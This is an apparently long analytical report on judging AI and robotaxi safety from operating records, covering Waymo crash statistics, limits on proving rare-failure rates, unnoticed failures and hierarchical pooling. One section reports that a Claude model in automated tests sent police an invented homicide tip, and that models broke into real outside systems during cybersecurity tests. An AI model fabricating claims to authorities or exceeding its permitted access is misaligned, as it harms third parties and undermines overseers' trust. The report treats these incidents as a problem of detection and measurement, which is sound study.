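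Waymo's cars covered 50 million driverless miles in the period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The human figure weights each city by how much people drive there, and Waymo's miles are distributed differently. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of human miles but 10% of Waymo's, and San Francisco for 12% of human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Reweighting the human rates by Waymo's miles changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

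The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and if all 372 counted, their rate would be 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 of those crashes, which seems unlikely. Of all the crashes they excluded, 16% showed some sign of police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, their rate would still be 44% below that of human drivers after adding every such crash back. The researchers also counted every uncertain case against Waymo, and these made up 39 of the 64 crashes they counted.

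Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but 4% more in Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure comes from just 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. A 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to 3.7 times as many, so the figure doesn't show whether Waymo did better or worse in Austin. Waymo's later record there, with 11 injury crashes against an expected 68, is much more informative.

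The San Francisco estimates are harder to reconcile. Teoh and colleagues' interval is 4% to 58% fewer crashes, while Waymo's is 87% to 93% for injuries. They differ partly because they count different outcomes, but the benchmarks are also far apart. Waymo's human injury rate for the city is 6.7 per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.3. Waymo allows for unreported crashes and weights the benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is probably fairer here, but the choice of benchmark can matter more than the margin of error.

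Across all cities, the two approaches give almost the same reduction in injuries, 82% and 81%, because Waymo's figures for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times the IIHS ones.

### How far the total reaches towards deaths

RAND's threshold of 275 million miles applies to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a truly driverless vehicle. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then hit the rider and drove off. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reported the rider's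 death.

RAND's calculation requires 578 million miles when there have been two deaths, over twice what Waymo had driven by June. That requirement is too strict because RAND's human rate counts each death once, even when several vehicles were in the crash. In the IIHS data, which allow a better comparison, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about 6 fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. They would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record falls just short of showing at 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

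At least one more fatal crash has happened since. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). With three fatal crashes, the fleet would need about 350 million miles to show a lower rate than human drivers. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it has probably driven about that far by now. If there have been no other fatal crashes, the fleet's total mileage is about enough to support a claim that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

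An assessor who leaves out these crashes because the Waymo didn't start them also has to leave out human drivers who didn't start the crashes they were in. This lowers the benchmark and increases the miles needed.

No single city has close to enough miles to show that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that would take 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 215 million with one. Phoenix has had one, the Tempe crash, in 92 million miles. Over the 67 million miles in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had only 1.5 fatal crashes on average, and none about a fifth of the time. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough for a significant result.

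Waymo's supporters can instead argue from more common harms. If injury crashes are down by 82% and serious ones by 95%, deaths are probably down too. Waymo adds that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

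This is a good argument for expecting fewer deaths, but it doesn't give the size of the reduction. An 82% fall in injuries implies an 82% fall in deaths only if the same share of injury crashes is fatal, and Waymo's crashes are a different mix from human ones. Two fatal crashes against an expected six is a 67% reduction, with an interval from 96% fewer to 21% more, which includes both an 82% reduction and no reduction. A system might also have a rare fault that causes few minor crashes but many deadly ones, and data on minor crashes would not reveal it.

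Injury counts are also biased because a Waymo can crash with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Only 19% of those injured or may have injured someone, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers on board. Having nobody in the car does improve safety, but it isn't evidence of better driving. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off are also down by 82%, so empty cars probably don't explain much of the reduction.

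### Missing cities, new roads and uncounted harms

Waymo shows a city's results only once it has enough miles there. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of both its combined total and its city comparisons. A cut-off based only on miles would do little harm. But at the end of that year, Waymo also said it had left Atlanta out because the results there weren't yet statistically significant, and significance depends partly on how the cars perform. A city where robotaxis crashed exactly as often as human drivers might never qualify. Waymo doesn't apply the rule that strictly, since its tables now include Atlanta's serious-injury result, which isn't significant. It would be simpler to show every city from the first mile, with a very wide interval.

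Expansion is a bigger problem for the argument. The figures cover surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo also carries passengers in Dallas, Houston and Nashville, is moving onto freeways, and announced in July that it would soon drive without a human in Denver. The total also combines miles from every software version, although at least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Applying the 82% figure to a Denver freeway in January is a changed-mix claim.

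Supporters can reply that the result has held in each new city so far. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, says that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. The reductions range only from 65% to 90%, while the human injury rate varies more than threefold between cities. That is a reason to expect a reduction in a sixth similar city, but Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Waymo decides whether a release is "safe enough" through a separate safety case, which combines tests and analysis before release, and uses the road data only as a check afterwards.

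No one else can repeat the exercise for most of its competitors either. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS study that might have been reported to the police, but it published too little about its mileage for the researchers to calculate a rate. IIHS wants regulators to fix this because current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

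Some harms don't appear as crashes. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Federal crash reports rarely capture such delays. A fault tied to one situation, such as passing stopped school buses, can also continue for months without much effect on a city's crash rate.

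### What a chatbot developer would need

A language-model developer could copy this method. Advice that leads to a death is too rare to count, but reviewers could check a random sample of conversations for milder errors, such as a wrong dose that the user could easily have caught. If they found 50 in 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 4 to 7 in 10,000. That is precise enough to compare two versions of a model or two large contexts.

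Chatbot developers would find the rest of the method harder to copy. Anthropic's usage reports show how conversations divide among tasks, which gives some idea of exposure by context, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of harms. Waymo has to report every crash with an injury, and its sensors usually register the impact, whereas a chatbot developer may never hear what a user did with its advice. The developer would also need a benchmark, perhaps the error rate of pharmacists or search engines for the same questions from the same kinds of people. To estimate deaths from minor errors, it would have to establish how often such errors lead to deaths. Road-safety researchers can start from decades of police records when they make the equivalent estimate for crashes.

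## The case that operating records cannot rule out rare harms

Even Waymo is only now reaching the mileage at which its death count is informative about safety, and some harms are much rarer than fatal car crashes. Sceptics have argued since the early 1990s that no realistic amount of operation can show that a system is safe from such harms. They also argue that the usual formulas overstate the evidence a clean record provides.

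### Rates too low to measure

Engineers usually want the computers that fly an aircraft to have a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated at NASA how much testing it would take to show this. A probability of 1 in a billion over ten hours means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

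Developers also fix the failures they find, but even with steady improvement, reaching the target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before, and at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years on average.

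Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system handles only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, showing that it meets the same target takes 1.3 years of testing. A reactor protection system is somewhat like this, since months or years can pass between demands. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than real use. A chatbot company can run thousands of test conversations at once, but it faces another problem that Butler and Finelli mention, which is that someone has to decide whether each answer was right. That can take longer than producing the answer.

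Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking how far ahead a clean record lets an assessor predict. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it gets through another s hours is

t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of a million more is only about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a short test must have been nearly as confident before it started. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the IEC 61508 standard acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with this kind of testing, although another part highly recommends it at the most demanding safety level.

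Butler and Finelli assumed that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. A popular chatbot gets far more exposure from its users. If it had a billion conversations a week, three weeks without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per billion conversations on average. But those conversations are with real people, and a system right at that limit would fail three times on average in the time it takes to collect this evidence. That might be tolerable for a wrong dose that a pharmacist would catch, but not for a disaster that must never happen, because it could happen before the evidence is complete.

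### Surprises that seldom repeat

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a different argument, about how many kinds of situations a car meets on the road. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and considers two ways this could happen.

If surprises occur once every million miles on average, there might be 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would then turn up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers could fix them all. Or there might be 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same test would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call the second distribution heavy-tailed, because many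 individually very rare events together make up much of the total.

Both cars would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. So testers can measure how dangerous a car is on average even when its surprises have a heavy tail. But a heavy tail defeats the plan of making the car safe by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them, a process Koopman criticises as "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018).

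Whether real roads are like this is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. He has since become more definite, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are too many unusual situations to catch them all, partly because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A car should stop and then drive on if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, but it should stay stopped if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole. He adds that retraining may not fix the problems engineers do find, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

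There is a simple way to estimate how much of the tail a record has missed. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n₁ is the number of contexts that appear exactly once in a record of N observations, then

share of future use in contexts never met ≈ n₁/N

To see why, suppose a randomly chosen observation had come last. Its context would have been new only if it appears nowhere else in the record, which has probability n₁/N. The next real observation should have about the same chance of coming from a new context.

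The same estimate works for kinds of surprise. With 100 kinds, nearly every kind recurs, so n₁ is close to zero and few new kinds remain. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is that 99% of future surprises will also be of new kinds. A developer can so learn something about the tail from how often surprises repeat, even though the two cars have the same failure rate.

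Suppose a chatbot company takes a random sample of 10,000 conversations, sorts them into contexts, and finds 150 contexts that appear only once. About 1.5% of future conversations should then fall in contexts missing from the sample, or about 450,000 of the next 30 million.

The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous those conversations are. The best available guide is the 150 one-off conversations, since each was in a context that the rest of the sample had missed. If reviewers found no failures among them, the upper bound on the average failure rate in new contexts is roughly 3/150, or 2%. But an average of 2% could mean that the chatbot fails occasionally in every new context, or that it fails every time in one new context out of 50. The failure rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million lottery tickets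 probably won't include a jackpot winner, so it will miss a tiny share of the outcomes but a large share of the prize money.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides its contexts. If it distinguishes every detail, each conversation becomes its own context, n₁ equals N, and all future use counts as new. The calculation also assumes that future conversations come from the same mix as the sample, so a launch in another country could raise the share of use in new contexts far above 1.5%.

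### When one outcome depends on another

The rule of three treats each demand as a separate chance to fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if that is wrong. They use a model with two quantities: x, the overall probability of failure on a demand, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n demands without a failure is then

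(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to the familiar (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x, however long the test lasts.

The paper's example is Sizewell B's target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If demands are independent, showing this at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 clean tests, by the formula used earlier. A system that fails exactly once in 10,000 demands on average then has a 1% chance of passing them all. That chance rises to 63% if λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, and to 99.99% if λ is 1 (full correlation). Under full correlation, even a system that fails on one demand in ten would have a 90% chance of a clean record.

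Salako and Zhao point out that successes can cluster because the tests are too easy, or because whatever checks the results doesn't recognise a failure. These problems could arise even with reactor software that operators reset after every demand, where full correlation sounds far-fetched. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help in either case.

They then ask how much a small doubt about independence should matter. Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few stated beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. One of their assessors is 63% confident beforehand that the system meets the target, and allows a 5% probability that the outcomes are positively correlated and 5% that they are negatively correlated. Putting those beliefs into their formula gives these results:

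| Demands without a failure | Confidence if outcomes are independent | Lowest confidence with the 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 46,000 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 17% |

The negative correlation makes almost no difference, but the positive correlation stops the assessor's worst-case confidence from rising much above 83%, and further successes after that peak lower it. A fairly good system with independent outcomes would still be expected to fail sometimes in a million demands, whereas one with fully correlated outcomes would very probably have no failures. As a run without failures gets longer, the tests therefore seem more likely to be incapable of producing one.

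This fall towards zero depends partly on the prior, which gives no weight to the possibility that the software is fault-free. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that the two kinds of confidence agree much better once the assessor allows for that possibility. The last row of the table still shows that a long record can't settle a doubt about whether the tests were real tests, but it isn't a good reason to distrust a well-understood system for having worked a million times.

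In a follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a clean one. An isolated failure followed by successes shows that the system can recover and that the testers can recognise a failure when it happens.

An outside event can cause many cars in a fleet to fail at the same time. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a city, so that every car faces the problem at once. If 98% of the cars cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same moment. Millions of miles driven on ordinary days include many encounters with a single broken light but perhaps none with a blackout.

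### Failures that nobody notices

So far a clean record has meant that no failures occurred, but in practice it means that nobody noticed any. Suppose people notice a fraction d of failures. The rate of noticed failures is then d × r, and it is this rate that the record bounds at 3/E. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore

r ≤ 3/(dE)

If people notice only one failure in ten, the bound is ten times looser. The fraction noticed can differ between contexts. In the example with 1,000 chatbot contexts, if reviewers catch a tenth of the failures in the busiest context, its bound rises from 0.75 to 7.5 per million conversations. If the rarest context is in a language that few reviewers read, and they catch only a hundredth of its failures, its bound rises from 750 to 75,000 per million.

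A clean record can't show what share of failures reviewers catch, because having no reported failures could mean that the system is safe or that the reviewers were careless. A company can plant known failures in its logs and count how many its reviewers find, but this only measures how well they find failures like the planted ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that a Claude model wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website during automated tests. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description,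 though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not prohibited submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police could have noticed it sooner, but the notification had gone to spam. Anyone counting such failures in August would have found none for July. Anthropic judges that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

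Even a careful search of a company's logs can also miss harms if it leaves out the relevant transcripts. Anthropic described in September how it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real outside systems, and found three. A fourth, from January, was found only in August because the search used to choose the transcripts had missed some that also had internet access, so d was zero for those transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence, but it still depends on the scan recognising such cases.

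### One crash in a small record

A small record can mislead even when failures are impossible to miss. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, which killed 113 people. The fleet had made between 80,000 and 90,000 flights by then. That crash raised its fatal crash rate from zero to about 12 per million flights, when roughly 1 per million was normal for large jets.

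Concorde was as dangerous just before its fatal crash as it was just after. At 85,000 flights, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate was 35 per million flights before the accident and 56 per million afterwards. Its record had never been long enough to show that it was as safe as other airliners. The crash didn't prove that it was less safe either, because an aircraft with the normal rate would have had about an 8% chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights.

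Less serious events, which a count of fatal crashes leaves out, provided better evidence. The accident began when a tyre burst and debris struck the wing, leading to a ruptured fuel tank. Tyres had burst or deflated on dozens of earlier flights, and in several cases debris had punctured a tank.

### What a defender of operating records can answer

The sceptics' calculations apply to very low failure rates, but many useful claims are about higher ones. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles is one every 1.8 million hours, over 5,000 times as frequent as the failures in Butler and Finelli's flight example. Butler and Finelli would class this rate as "moderate reliability", a range they accept experiments can usefully measure. Injury crashes are more frequent still. For Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to continue, future driving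 only has to be similar enough to past driving, and the cars need not have met every possible situation.

Correlated failures and missed failures are also less of a problem for Waymo's injury data. Its 183 injury crashes occurred in five cities, so one bad evening can't account for them, and an injury crash is hard to hide. Koopman himself writes that safety depends on whether people are willing to live with the remaining risk, not on catching every unusual situation. A car can face a heavy tail of surprises and still have a low injury rate if it usually slows down or stops when it can't interpret a situation.

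For harms that are too rare to measure, developers can use other evidence and change the design, for example by adding a simpler backup like the one at Sizewell B. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who help when a car meets something unfamiliar. Koopman thinks robotaxis need these staff for general use, but says they can help only if the car detects that it needs them and the person understands the scene, has time to act and makes no mistake. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations where they need help.

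Butler and Finelli show why it is dangerous to multiply the failure rates of such layers together. They imagine three versions of a program, each failing once in 100,000 hours, that vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose that two of them make the same mistake once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no shared failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it is. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

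A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of the model's safety training and a separate filter, because an unusual phrasing might get past both. If each lets through 1 harmful request in 1,000, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. It would be 1 in a million if the two failed independently, but the developer would need evidence about both safeguards together to claim that.

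## Sharing evidence between contexts with hierarchical models

The bounds so far either pool the data from all contexts or treat each context separately. Pooling can hide poor safety in one context, and separation leaves rare contexts with almost no data. Neither approach fits a system that runs the same software everywhere, because its record in one context is some evidence about the others. A car that yields to pedestrians in Phoenix will probably yield to them in Austin too, though perhaps not equally well.

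Partial pooling uses evidence from other contexts. The usual tool is a hierarchical model, in which failures vary by chance within each context and failure rates vary between contexts. The basic model treats contexts as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests one is riskier than another.

### The Gamma-Poisson model

Let context i have exposure e_i, failure rate r_i and y_i observed failures. If failures are independent, y_i follows a Poisson distribution with mean e_i r_i. The probability of the observed count then depends on the rate through

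r_i^(y_i) × exp(−e_i r_i)

The second level needs a distribution for the rates themselves. Statisticians often choose the Gamma distribution because it makes the algebra easy. Its density is proportional to

r^(a−1) × exp(−br)

with mean a/b and variance a/b². The standard deviation is 1/√a times the mean, so a large a describes contexts that are much alike, and a small a describes contexts that differ widely.

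Multiplying the two expressions gives r^(a+y_i−1) × exp(−(b+e_i)r), which is another Gamma distribution, with a + y_i in place of a and b + e_i in place of b. Its mean is the partially pooled estimate:

(a + y_i)/(b + e_i)

The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen a failures in b units of exposure, so b acts as borrowed exposure. The estimate is also a weighted average of the context's own failure rate, y_i/e_i, and the prior mean, with weight e_i/(b + e_i) on the context's own rate and the rest on the prior mean. A context with exposure equal to b gets an estimate halfway between the two.

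*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies this model to power sources that suddenly disconnect from the electricity grid, or "trip", with a separate prior for each of six types of source. A cable between England and France tripped 53 times in four years, so its estimate depends almost entirely on its own record. Some wind farms never tripped. Using their observed rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation, but the prior keeps their estimates above zero.

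### Three contexts of a chatbot

An assessor can often estimate a and b from the spread between contexts. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 conversations in each of 20 chatbot contexts for mild errors and find an average of 6 per context. If every context had the same failure rate, the variance of the 20 counts would be about 6, because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. If the variance is 18, the extra 12 comes from real differences between contexts. Dividing 12 by 10,000² gives the variance of the failure rates, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Since b is the mean rate divided by this variance, b is 0.0006/(1.2 × 10⁻⁷), or 5,000 conversations. Multiplying b by the mean rate gives an a of 3.

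Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. Quigley, Bedford and Walls apply it to railway accidents in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*. They consider an estimate of zero too optimistic for a type of accident that has never happened, but the usual cautious substitutes can be too pessimistic.

Now take three more contexts of the same chatbot. The table gives failure rates per 10,000 conversations, with 95% upper bounds in brackets.

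| Context | Conversations | Failures | Separate | Fully pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100,000 | 50 | 5.0 (6.3) | 5.3 (6.6) | 5.0 (6.2) |
| Middling | 10,000 | 9 | 9.0 (15.7) | 5.3 (6.6) | 8.0 (12.1) |
| Thin | 500 | 0 | 0 (60) | 5.3 (6.6) | 5.5 (11.4) |

Partial pooling barely changes the estimate for the busy context. It moves the middling context's estimate a third of the way towards the prior mean of 6. The thin context benefits most, with a bound five times tighter than its own data would give. Without pooling, it would need about 2,600 clean conversations to get the same bound.

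But the prior alone gives a bound of 12.6, before any data from the thin context. The 500 clean conversations lower it only to 11.4, so nearly all the evidence behind that figure comes from other contexts. The partially pooled bounds are also probability statements that depend on the prior, and they treat a and b as known. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on a and b, which usually makes the bounds looser.

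### When no context has failed

The method for finding b relied on some contexts failing more often than others. A record without failures contains no such differences, so it gives very little information about how much the contexts differ. The assessor's prior then largely determines how much evidence from one context counts towards another.

Take 20 contexts with 50,000 conversations each and no serious failures in any of them. Two assessors both expect an average of 1 failure per million conversations. One has a narrow prior, with a = 10 and b = 10 million, under which rates typically differ from the average by about a third. The other has a wide prior, with a = 0.1 and b = 100,000, under which most contexts are almost perfectly safe and a few are far worse than average. The chance that all 20 contexts have clean records is

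(b/(b + 50,000))^(20a)

| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the clean record | 37% | 44% |
| Estimate for each context, per million | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 95% upper bound for each context, per million | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Chance that at least one context exceeds 10 per million | practically zero | 20% |
| Estimate for a context after its first failure, per million | 1.1 | 7.3 |

After a million conversations without a failure, someone who began with even odds on the two priors would favour the wide one by only about 55 to 45. Yet the assessor with the narrow prior can claim that no context exceeds 10 failures per million, while the assessor with the wide prior sees a one in five chance that this claim is false. If a first failure then occurred, the assessor with the narrow prior would attribute it to chance, while the other would raise the estimate for that context elevenfold.

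A longer clean record would eventually count against the narrow prior, but only because its average of 1 per million would be too high. An equally narrow prior around a lower average would fit the record well, so we still wouldn't know how much contexts differ.

The choice of distribution also affects the estimates. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) estimates side-effect rates with a prior that lets some rates be exactly zero. Where nobody has reported a side effect, the model multiplies the usual Gamma-Poisson estimate by one minus the probability that the true rate is zero. If that probability is one half, the estimate is half what the usual model would give from the same data. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a single prior.

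### A context unlike the others

Partial pooling can do harm when one context isn't exchangeable with the rest. Suppose the thin context consists of thirteen-year-olds asking about medicines, and its true failure rate is 60 per 10,000, ten times the average. Reviewers check 500 conversations and find 3 failures, the expected number. The context's own data give the correct rate, with an upper bound of 155 per 10,000. With a = 3 and b = 5,000, the partially pooled estimate is 10.9 and its upper bound is 19, less than a third of the true rate.

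In the model, chance is the main explanation for the three failures because the prior probability of a rate of 60 or more is about 1 in 22 billion. If failures kept occurring at the true rate, reviewers would have to check 4,000 conversations and find 24 failures before the estimate reached half the true rate.

One remedy is to add covariates, which are known features that might affect the failure rate. The model becomes

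log r_i = β₀ + β₁x_i + α_i

where x_i might be 1 for contexts used mainly by minors and 0 for the rest, β₁ measures the effect of that feature, and α_i is the remaining difference between contexts. Only these remaining differences then have to be exchangeable. The estimate for the thirteen-year-olds moves towards the average for minors instead of the average for everyone. But this works only if the company has data from several contexts used by minors, and if someone thought to include the feature.

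A related remedy is to make the pool more uniform. In *Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation*, Quigley, Hardman and colleagues note that this makes empirical Bayes more accurate, and propose doing it by combining expert judgement with data.

A heavier-tailed prior gives extreme rates more probability. Suppose the assessor keeps the original prior for 95% of contexts but allows that the other 5% belong to a riskier group, with an average rate of 50 per 10,000 (a = 1 and b = 200). After 3 failures in 500 conversations, the estimate for the thirteen-year-olds rises from 10.9 to 34, and the bound rises from 19 to 95, which includes the true rate. For a context with no failures in 500 conversations, the bound rises only from 11.4 to 11.9.

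The 5% is a guess, so the assessor should try other values. With 1% in the riskier group, the estimate falls to 18 and the bound to 66. If a decision depends on whether the rate is below 50, both percentages give the same answer, because neither bound is below 50. If the answer did change, the assessor would need more data from that context, because no choice of prior can replace that data.

### Crash rates in four cities

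Insurers have to price coverage for robotaxis in cities where the cars have hardly driven, and partial pooling can help. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analyzes 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, taken from federal reports and counted regardless of fault. One part of the analysis uses Bühlmann-Straub credibility, an actuarial method that gives each city's own crash rate a weight of e/(e + K), where K corresponds to b. The table gives rates in crashes per million miles.

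| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply a borrowed exposure of about 56 million miles, more than any of the cities had. If the crashes followed a Poisson model, the spread between the four rates would imply less than 1 million miles, and Austin's estimate would stay near 9.7. Jang's figure is much higher because it comes from the variation within each city, between software versions and from quarter to quarter. That variation was evidently far greater than chance would produce.

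Austin's own rate is uncertain because Jang had no mileage by city for these months and divided the total according to each city's share of all miles up to December 2025. If Austin's service was growing faster than the others, its cars drove more than the estimated 7.3 million miles and their true crash rate was below 10.2. Partial pooling can't be relied on to correct this error because it adjusts for small samples, not for incorrect mileage.

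Jang also fitted a fuller model, with covariates for roads, weather and night driving and separate terms for cities and software versions. A common default prior for the spread between cities gave predictions for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a tighter prior. On the model's logarithmic scale, this prior has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and fitting changed these only to 0.38 and 0.29. The data covered hundreds of crashes but only four cities, so they added almost nothing about how much cities differ beyond what the covariates explain. Data from four cities could also do little to separate the effects of six covariates.

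Jang objects to treating cities as exchangeable, since a new city may resemble some existing ones more than others. Jang's model therefore includes a measure of similarity between cities, learned from features such as road layout, population and past crashes of human drivers. To test it, Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three. Using a single rate for all cities gave a total score of −133 (higher is better), far worse than the exchangeable model's −28 and the learned similarity measure's −30. The similarity measure made no visible difference compared with the exchangeable model. In simulations where the learned measure was correct by design, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over a simpler measure.

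The model's predictions for new cities also look too low. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, less than half the rate in the safest existing city. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the software-version term, which multiplies the rate by six for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes.

In *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), partial pooling also predicted road crashes better than a single set of estimates shared by all seven classes of road. The difference in predictive score was 4,780 (standard error 225). Together, these results are good evidence that merging everything predicts badly, but they don't show that partial pooling is better than keeping contexts separate. Jang's test gave the model no data from the city it was predicting, so a separate estimate was impossible. The road study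 left out separate estimates because every class had plenty of data.

### Why repeated runs do not replace new contexts

The amount of data within each context and the number of contexts limit a study in different ways. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work this out for AI agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks. Suppose testers choose M tasks at random from a larger population and run the agent N times on each. The variance of the average success rate is then

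(between-task variance + within-task variance)/M

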